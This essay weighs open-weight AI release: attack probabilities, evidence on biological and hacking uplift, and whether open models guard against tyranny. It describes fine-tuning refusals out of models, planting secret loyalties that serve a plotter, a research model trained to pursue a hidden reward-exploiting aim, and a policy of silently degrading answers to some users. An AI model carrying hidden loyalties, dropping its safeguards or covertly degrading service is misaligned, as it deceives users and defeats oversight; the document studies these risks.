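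The conflict mostly disappears if one averages over a wide range of possible dangers, as Bostrom does. If the expected number of attacks could be anything from one a century to a hundred a year, with each tenfold range equally likely, the average chance of an attack in a given year is about 56 per cent. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it to about 49 per cent, which removes 13 per cent of the risk. The effect is small because, in much of the range, either the risk was already low or half the attackers would still make an attack almost certain.

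The low figure therefore depends on not knowing how bad the danger is. Someone with good evidence that the yearly risk is about 1 per cent should expect to halve it by halving the residual. Defenders of open weights can fairly apply the same argument to increases in the number of able people. If the danger is as uncertain as Bostrom thinks, a release that doubled that number would add little to the risk, but one that multiplied it by a thousand would move the world three tenfold steps towards disaster, out of a range of about four.

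### One developer is enough to publish

Access to open weights follows the best-shot rule. The public gets the most capable model that any developer publishes, even if every other developer holds back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analysed such decisions, in which any one of several agents can act alone and affect everyone, in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

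In their model of what they call the unilateralist's curse, all the agents want what is best for everyone. Each one estimates the value of the act, with a random error that averages zero, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the act is harmful and each agent has a chance p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for attacks. In one of their cases the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a single agent gets it wrong about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents the chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent, and with ten it would be about 82 per cent.

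One of their historical cases closely resembles the dispute over open weights. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and they all kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but they thought secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine's staff were wrong. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to import a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and nobody could recall them, as is the case with published weights.

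The authors suggest that agents in this position should consult one another, defer to a vote or an institution, or set a higher threshold for acting. In one of their examples, a lone agent should act if the estimated value is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explains the reasoning. An agent's choice matters only if everyone else has held back, and their restraint is evidence that the act is harmful. For AI developers this evidence is weak, because a company may keep its weights private only to sell access.

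Institutions have sometimes worked. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following February. But a national law can leave the same problem unsolved between countries, because the most permissive country then decides for all of them. For instance, an American rule on testing models before release would not bind Chinese developers.

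The formula probably overstates the danger from a given number of developers, because they run similar tests and so tend to make the same mistakes. It also leaves out financial incentives, which could lead them all to publish or all to withhold. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, objects more broadly that people who acted alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, have often done great good, and that society already discourages such people enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that history would have gone better if everyone had followed their advice. Hornbein adds that where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, people widely understand the danger and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The case of *The Progressive* counts against this, as does the disagreement among AI developers about how dangerous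 their models are.

A rule that let any one government or company block a release would create the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues show that when every member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides and the group rejects too many good proposals. They give the United Nations Security Council as an example.

### Resistance as a threshold benefit

One person can leak a secret document, as Daniel Ellsberg did with the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, but defeating a ruler who means to stay in power usually takes many people. Resistance of this kind is a threshold benefit, meaning that contributions add up as they do under the sum rule but achieve little until the total is large enough.

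Imagine a country with 150 organisations that could obstruct such a ruler, including courts, newspapers, unions and city governments. He fails if at least 100 of them resist. Suppose each organisation resists with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k resist is the number of ways to choose k organisations out of 150, multiplied by r^k × (1 − r)^(150 − k). Adding this up for every k from 100 to 150 gives the chance that the ruler fails.

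| Chance that each organisation resists | Chance that at least 100 of 150 resist |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 60% | 6% |
| 65% | 37% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 75% | 99% |

At 60 per cent, 90 organisations resist on average, and the actual number rarely differs from that by more than 12, so it is usually below 100. At 75 per cent, the average is 112.5, and the number seldom falls below 100.

Suppose that access to a model the ruler can't switch off makes each organisation ten percentage points more likely to resist. If each was 40 per cent likely to resist before, the chance of success stays far below one in a thousand. If each was 60 per cent likely, the chance of success rises from 6 to 84 per cent. If each was 85 per cent likely, they would almost certainly have won without the model. The effect of the same modest gain therefore depends on how strong the resistance already is. This example doesn't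 show how much a model would actually help the resistance, or whether it would help the ruler more.

Adding organisations helps if a fixed number must resist, but can hurt if a fixed share must. If a fixed 100 are enough, adding 50 more, each with a 60 per cent chance of resisting, raises the chance of success from 6 to nearly 100 per cent. But if two thirds must resist, adding the same 50 lowers it to under 3 per cent, because the share that resists in a larger group stays closer to its average of 60 per cent. Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes, relies on the same effect. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of the theorem, because the curse depends on a group's most extreme member, who becomes more extreme as the group grows.

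Organisations may also succeed or fail together, especially if they depend on the same supplier. Suppose all 150 use one company's closed model, and the ruler has an even chance of forcing the company to cut them off. Each organisation has a 90 per cent chance of resisting if it keeps the model and a 60 per cent chance if it loses it, which averages 75 per cent. If each resisted independently with a 75 per cent chance, the chance that at least 100 resist would be about 99 per cent. It is only about 53 per cent here because they all lose the model at once. Running copies of an open model on their own machines would remove this particular danger. If resistance is weak on average, though, a change that affects every organisation can help. When each has an independent 60 per cent chance of resisting, the chance that at least 100 resist is about 6 per cent. It rises to about 42 per cent if the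 chance of resisting is equally likely to be 50 per cent for all of them or 70 per cent for all of them. A scandal that stirs every organisation at once could therefore save a resistance that would otherwise fail.

### Weighing one release

A release can change both the chance of an attack and the chance of successful resistance. Suppose it raises the number of people able to attack from 10,000 to a million, while q stays at one in a million. Suppose it also raises each organisation's chance of resisting from 40 to 50 per cent. The yearly chance of an attack rises from 1 to 63 per cent, and resistance remains hopeless. Suppose another release raises the number of able people from 10,000 to only 11,000, and each organisation's chance of resisting from 60 to 75 per cent. The yearly chance of an attack rises from 1 to 1.1 per cent, while resistance goes from probably failing to almost certainly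 succeeding.

In both cases attacks are a weakest-link harm and resistance is a threshold benefit, so that difference alone can't settle whether to publish the model. The decision depends on how many people the model would newly enable to attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how close the resistance already is to its threshold. It also depends on how often each danger arises, because the risk of attack returns every year, while the gain in resistance matters only if somebody tries to seize power. These probabilities don't measure the size of either harm, since an attack might kill a thousand people or a billion, and a tyranny might last five years or five centuries.

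## How much open models help people who want to cause mass casualties

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds, given what people could already do without it. A model that only repeats what an encyclopedia says about a disease adds almost none, but one that got an untrained person through laboratory work he would otherwise have failed at would add a lot.

### Added risk, and compared with what

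In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step method. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, shows what open models add to the risk, assesses how easily the defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. They applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including one on biological weapons. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the danger, but they didn't claim that the studies were wrong.

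Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models considerable for faked sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier for non-experts to produce. In early 2024 they judged the added risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models.

How much a new open model appears to help attackers depends on whether the developer compares it with a search engine, a closed model whose safeguards may or may not hold, or the open models that people have already downloaded. The last comparison makes sense for a company deciding about a single release, since withholding it would not remove the others. But if each release made attackers 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the best earlier open model did, ten releases would make them about 2.6 times as likely to succeed,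 even though every developer could truthfully report that its own model added little. A government setting a rule for all releases would therefore need to compare them with a fixed baseline.

A comparison made on release day can also go out of date, because users keep fine-tuning a model and connecting it to new tools. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes predefined triggers for re-evaluating a model, and notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what was available before. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that their method covers only dangers somebody has thought of, so it would miss a Bostrom-style black ball.

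### Where attackers fail

An attacker needs the intent to kill, the knowledge of how to do it, the materials, the practical skill to make a weapon and a way to deliver it. A model helps most obviously with knowledge, since it can explain technical literature and answer follow-up questions. It might also help with practical skill, by suggesting why an experiment failed, and with planning the delivery. It can't provide materials, and it doesn't usually create the intent to kill, though people may be more willing to try if they think they would succeed.

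A model can help most at the steps where people most often fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a would-be attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding the knowledge, 20 per cent of getting the materials, 2 per cent of managing the practical work and 20 per cent of delivering the weapon. If the steps are independent, his overall chance of success is the product of these, or 1 in 2,500. Perfect help with knowledge would double that to 1 in 1,250, while perfect help with the practical work would raise it fiftyfold, to 1 in 50.

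This is why a model's ability to recite dangerous facts is weak evidence of danger. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They add that information may not be a major barrier to such an attack. If attackers mostly fail in the lab, the important evidence is what people can do in a lab with a model's help.

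### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public experiment of this kind is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both groups received only safety training and a short course on using language models. They were given goals and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest alone.

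The three core tasks modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a modified virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is too small to suggest that models hindered people. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40 per cent of people with models and 19 per cent of those without to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

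Other measures were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The researchers also split the four tasks that followed a basic skills test into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead at 21 of them. Once the low completion rates were clear, they pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which estimates a range of plausible effects. It estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For those models and users, some benefit is therefore likely, with a probability of about 86 per cent, but a very large one is unlikely.

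Small gains at each task could multiply into a large gain overall. If models made success at each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely, the chance of finishing all three would nearly triple. But the same analysis estimated a gain of only 1.32 times for the whole core sequence. The models helped most with the cell work, which more than half of the internet group managed anyway. They helped much less with assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of the models' help, while people without them became more confident that models would have helped.

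The trial left out much of what a real attacker has to do. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and they never joined the tasks into one continuous project. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for advice. A more practised user would also probably show a model photographs of their work, which forty per cent of the model group never did. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

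All the models in the trial were closed, but their developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off, so the trial is a fair guide to how much open models of similar ability would help similar people. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5, which the participants could use for the last two weeks. If ability in biology matches general ability, the trial's results apply roughly to the best open models of that spring, but they can't show what stronger models would do. Without models, about one person in fifteen finished the core sequence, so perfect advice could in principle raise the success rate fifteenfold, and the 2025 models fell far short of that.

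### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

A skilled attacker is a more serious threat than a novice with a chatbot. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what such an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

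They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then trained it further on biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and tested it on written questions about laboratory know-how, experimental protocols and planning an attack. They also trained and tested it on hacking, using a set of security exercises.

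OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of its o3 model that did not refuse requests. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help towards making known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, and worse than o3 at hacking.

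The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the open models at biology, but by small margins. It beat DeepSeek's R1 by about three to five points on the outside tests. OpenAI had not retrained the rival models in the same way, so they could probably be made more capable than their scores suggest, which would mean gpt-oss added even less than it seems to have. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add at most a small amount of biological capability, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it.

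That seems right for gpt-oss in August 2025, as far as written tests can show. But OpenAI was judging its own product. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI had no outside oversight and measured risk against a shifting baseline. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The study's findings don't apply to those models or to any later ones, so they aren't evidence that retraining an open model in 2026 is harmless. A stronger model gives the attacker a better starting point. Wallace and colleagues also ran no laboratory tests. Their retrained model might have helped real people less than its scores imply, as the models in the novice trial did.

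### What developers report about newer closed models

Closed models have improved a good deal since then, and on paper many of them outdo specialists. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now beat people with doctorates at open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, where they score up to 60 per cent above the expert baseline, and at writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory problems.

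Anthropic sorts the danger from chemical and biological weapons into two levels. The outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that a model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and here Anthropic asks whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up.

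In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as CB-1. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic is less worried about smaller models. It thinks Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, though it is uncertain about this.

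These levels are decisions about precautions, not measurements. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology in August 2025, while the novices in Massachusetts were still struggling to assemble DNA with help from models of the same period. A developer may sensibly take precautions before it knows that a model is dangerous. It also has reasons to understate or overstate the danger, since finding a new danger could delay a product, and stressing the danger of unsafeguarded models makes competitors' open releases look reckless. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 want independent risk assessments and more tests with human participants. As far as they know, Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dates from May 2026, before even Mythos 5 came out.

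In September Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't enforce such a difference.

### When open models might match them

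These system cards don't show the biological abilities of open models, but we can estimate them from the general lag of about three to eight months behind closed models. If biology follows the same pattern, open models would have matched ChatGPT Agent between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, and would match Mythos 5 between September 2026 and February 2027. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro has already reached the general level of Fable 5.1. By this reasoning, the help that Anthropic worried about in June may already be available without safeguards.

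That inference is tentative, for two reasons. Public scores can overstate how capable open models are. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading models, while CAISI puts it about eight months behind. AISI also warns that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities.

Scores on written science tests give some support to the inference. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the open model scored 91 per cent on a test of graduate-level science and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93, a difference within the margin of error. On a set of harder science problems, GLM-5.2 scored about 75 and Mythos Preview 83. The gap in hacking was much wider, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21 on one test and Mythos Preview 57. But the graduate-level test is now so easy for the best models that its scores hardly distinguish them, and neither science test involves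 laboratory work.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. It answered more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. An attacker could train away its remaining refusals, and CAISI did not check whether its answers were accurate. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered natural science but not biological misuse, and the British and American governments' joint test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. None of these evaluations shows whether an open model would help someone make a biological weapon.

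### Hacking needs no laboratory

An attacker who uses a model to break into computers avoids most of the difficulties of a biological attack. There are no cells to keep alive, and the model can do the work itself instead of explaining it to a beginner. Causing mass death would take more steps, though, because the attacker would have to disable something like a hospital system or a water supply and keep it disabled. The evidence about open models' abilities is much better for hacking than for biology, but it concerns break-ins rather than deaths.

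AISI bases its estimate that open models trail by four to seven months on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, some suited to people with little security experience and others to professionals with more than ten years of it. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

The other kind of test is a simulated company network, which a model must attack from start to finish without help. AISI estimates that the largest one it describes, with 32 steps and about 20 machines, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months old and not among the leaders. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the separate tasks,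 because it has fewer networks to test on. A long attempt cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, so a person with little money could afford many attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. In another test, the evaluators gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

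By July 2026, a model on its way to public release could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network once somebody had given it access. UK AISI and CAISI point out that the simulated network was built with a route to complete the attack, and that nobody was defending it or responding to alarms. A well-run hospital should be harder to attack, but many organisations are not well run. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk, but their finding is too old to settle the matter. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not much change the balance between attackers and defenders. Both assumptions need rechecking with each new generation of models.

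Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would reach that level between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will make the same jump, and Kimi K3 was still well short of that level in July.

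### Alarm and doubt

The case for alarm combines the results of the written tests with the fact that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, cites results in which the best closed models outperformed virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems. It also quotes a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, which describes assessments that put models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices acquire biological weapons. The post warns that no company can keep dangerous users from getting such help from an open model.

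Doubters accept the test scores but question whether they predict success in a laboratory. The novice trial is their best evidence, and at least one later result supports them. Anthropic ran a trial in which people used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, no participant produced a plan that experts judged both highly improved by the model and credible to carry out. It also describes the model as tending to overcomplicate things and being bad at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. This evidence is second-hand and concerns a closed model from the spring, but it is consistent with the novices' results in the laboratory.

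Doubters also point out that few people combine a wish to kill on this scale with the patience to learn how. In the Massachusetts study, 25 of the 153 novices dropped out or missed too many sessions, even though they were paid by the hour and offered a bonus for finishing. A fanatic might be more persistent, but he would also have to find his own materials and equipment without attracting attention, and a better model would not remove that obstacle.

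The usual historical example is the cult Aum Shinrikyo. It had money, trained scientists and several years to work, yet nobody is known to have died from its attempts with biological agents. It did kill more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, far fewer than such a group might have killed. This is a reason to doubt that open models would help much, because money and scientific training were not enough. But if the cult failed through mistakes that a good adviser would have caught, a sufficiently good model could have made it much more dangerous. The models of 2025 often introduced new mistakes. The most important question here is whether the models of late 2026 catch more mistakes than they introduce, and written tests can't answer it.

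Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warn against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of observed misuse is some evidence about the safety of models people have had for a year or two, but almost none about models that have only just reached the level of capability at which developers began to worry.

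People whose skills fall between those of novices and experts may be the most worrying. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, while Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned attackers with ample resources. Someone working alone with a year or two of laboratory training fits neither description. He can already do much of the practical work, and he is better able than a novice to notice a model's mistakes and ask it useful questions. Hong and colleagues think such background knowledge may explain why AI has helped trained researchers more than it helped their volunteers. If so, the trial understates how much an open model would help people like him, who far outnumber expert virologists.

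## How wide access to AI could prevent tyranny

People who defend open weights weigh these dangers against the danger that a few people will use AI to rule everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to guard the prisons, read the mail and collect the taxes, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who were trying to take over the Soviet government wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

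If machines could do the fighting, spying and office work, a ruler would have fewer people to persuade and less to fear from a general strike. Rose Hadshar makes this point in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a summary of her work for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She argues that automation lowers the value of human labour and lets a small group with a large AI workforce do what once required many people to cooperate.

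### How a small group could seize power with AI

Hadshar also wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. It describes three ways a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might take over a country.

One route to tyranny is to build a workforce of AI systems that obey a single person. A president might replace soldiers and civil servants with systems trained to follow his orders, and justify the training as a way to make them reliable. Human soldiers can refuse an order they think is illegal, but these systems would carry it out. This route depends on AI and robots that can replace people in combat, which armies are still a long way from having.

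Someone could also seize power by giving AI systems a secret loyalty. A person who controls a model's training, such as a company's chief executive or a spy on its staff, could teach it to serve him while it appears to serve everyone. If engineers then used that model to build other systems, perhaps including military ones, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Davidson and his co-authors point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside. A plotter might therefore need to corrupt only a small part of a country's forces.

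The remaining route is exclusive access to the best systems. If a laboratory's models began doing most of its research, its progress could speed up sharply, and its leaders could keep the results to themselves. They would then have far better help than anyone else with hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion.

In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10 per cent. No such coup has ever happened, so his estimate is a judgement with no past cases to base it on.

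Open weights might obstruct some of these plans. But defenders of open weights often merge three claims: that open models help individuals resist, that they stop a few companies from dominating everyone else, and that they prevent coups. An activist writing a good leaflet with an open model is evidence for the first claim, but it is very little evidence about whether open models would stop a general with an army of drones.

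### Private use by dissidents

Alex Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which supports activists in authoritarian countries. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), a Journal of Democracy essay, he imagines a dissident who has to plan a protest before dawn. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. If she runs an open model on her own laptop, her questions stay there. He adds that closed services usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian rule don't have.

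He says the foundation worked with dozens of prominent activists over the past year, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia, Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. Activists used AI assistants to make online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more safely, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

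These are useful things, and small groups of activists probably couldn't have afforded programmers to make them. But Gladstein is describing his own programme, and he doesn't compare these groups with similar ones that went without AI. The examples also don't isolate the effect of open weights. Gladstein writes in *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) that the foundation changed course when OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into an assistant that can carry out tasks, became popular in January 2026. OpenClaw works with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini as well as with DeepSeek. An activist who runs it on a closed model gets much the same help, but without the privacy.

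Gladstein concedes that running AI locally is "still in the early stages", and that models small enough for a phone can't power the assistants activists need. A dissident therefore needs a fairly good computer, or has to rent one and trust its owner. Her own laptop is private only until the police seize it or infect it with spyware. And if her assistant sends messages and searches the web, it leaves traces no matter where the model runs.

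China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, so his further claim that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like that is too strong. People can still carry the files across a border and copy them, but a ban makes it risky to have them. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, cites the copy machine as a precedent. Soviet dissidents used copiers to spread forbidden writing, but a manufacturer can build in a fingerprint that links each page to the machine that printed it. A government could likewise require computers to report which models they run.

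The police can download the same model as the dissident. The best reply from defenders of open weights is that a state like China trains its own models and gains little from one more, while the dissident may have had nothing comparable. This argument about marginal risk seems right for China. It is less convincing for a poor dictatorship that could never train a model but can rent enough servers to run one. Its secret police may have millions of recorded calls to sort through, and every extra machine lets them get through more, whereas the dissident needs one good plan quickly. Nobody has measured whether the police or the dissident gains more.

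### When a supplier cuts people off

Users of closed models can lose access to them quickly. According to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening every user was so complicated that the company took both models offline for everyone. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6.

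This case shows that one order to one company can take a model away from everybody, including users the order didn't mention. The people affected were mostly businesses and the government's concern was security, so this was not an attempt to silence an opposition. A supplier may also cut off access without a legal order. In *HRF Condemns WP Engine for Blocking the Tyranny Tracker in Russia* (2026), the Human Rights Foundation complained that the company hosting one of its websites had blocked the site in Russia at the Kremlin's request, without a court order.

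A downloaded model would have kept working in either case, and this is the best-supported political argument for open weights. The argument holds only for the version people already have. They can adapt that version to their own purposes, but as Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, having the weights doesn't give them a frontier laboratory's ability to build a better one. They have to wait for a developer to publish one.

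At present that developer is probably Chinese. Singapore's flagship model and two models partly funded by the Japanese government are all built on Chinese open weights, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. In July, 29 countries signed up to a new organisation in Shanghai that will spread Chinese AI abroad but, according to the same article, could also ration access to it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that China, too, would not want models as strong as Mythos to be open if it thought them risky. Beijing can't take back the weights Singapore already has, but if it stopped new releases, Singapore could be left with an outdated model.

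A more awkward problem is that a supplier of open weights can't cut off any user, whether a dissident or a ruler. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the American government can run them on classified computers, disconnected from any outside network, with "no usage policy to negotiate". Anthropic, by contrast, had insisted on its usage policy in a dispute with the government that led to a legal challenge.

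Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train their models to refuse to help with coups. A model that refused would replace some of the protection that the KGB officers gave in 1991. But if the weights are public, a ruler's engineers can train the refusal away, just as a poisoner can. Open models are weaker than the best closed ones, but the ruler may not need the best model to sort through his opponents' mail.

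Suppliers of closed models don't always use their power to refuse. OpenAI has offered to adapt ChatGPT to the language and culture of partner countries, and *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*, an article in The Preamble, asks whether the version sold to an undemocratic government would give women and minorities the same information about their rights. Whether a closed model restrains a ruler depends on whether the company is willing to lose his business or face his anger.

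### Limiting the power of AI companies

The evidence that open models reduce the market power of the largest AI companies is much better, because it comes from prices and sales. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to whichever model a customer picks. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June 2026. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the open model GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. That somewhat overstates how close GLM-5.2 is, since CAISI judged it to be about six months behind overall, but plenty of customers will accept a slightly less capable model at that price.

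The price is low partly because no single company controls the supply. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any firm with servers can offer an open model, so Amazon, Microsoft and smaller specialists compete to run the same one, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Open models and the organisations that make them have also multiplied faster than their closed counterparts since 2023, according to research cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025).

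Customers of OpenRouter have chosen a service built for switching between models, so they aren't typical. Open models also earn much less than their share of use would suggest. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that they now do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 per cent of the revenue. Low prices explain part of that gap, but closed companies still take nearly all the revenue and can spend it on the next generation of models.

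Open weights also do not reduce other concentrations of power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges that a few firms would still control the supply of chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, has bought Hugging Face, the library from which Gladstein's dissident downloads her model.

Alexander sees the stakes as whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". If AI becomes as necessary as electricity, people who own their models won't need a company's permission to work. He thinks there are other ways to secure that freedom, but that they are fewer and harder. The open letter led by Microsoft makes a similar case from history, crediting open-source software with giving American engineers and entrepreneurs their own foundation to build on.

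All this concerns companies, and a competitive market doesn't necessarily restrain a government. A president can send the same order to ten companies as easily as to three, but with ten there is a better chance that somebody will refuse or tell a newspaper. If several of the companies are abroad, the president may have no authority over them. Having more companies therefore gives some protection, but low token prices on OpenRouter are not evidence of that protection.

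### Looking for hidden loyalties

A secret loyalty is useful to a plotter only while it stays secret, so letting outsiders examine models could help prevent a coup. Developers sometimes change how a model behaves without telling users. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Researchers objected and the company reversed the policy. This was a commercial precaution and nothing like a coup, but customers would have had trouble telling whether a bad answer was deliberate.

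In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came close to testing how much a model's weights help an inspector. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and the training data all found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

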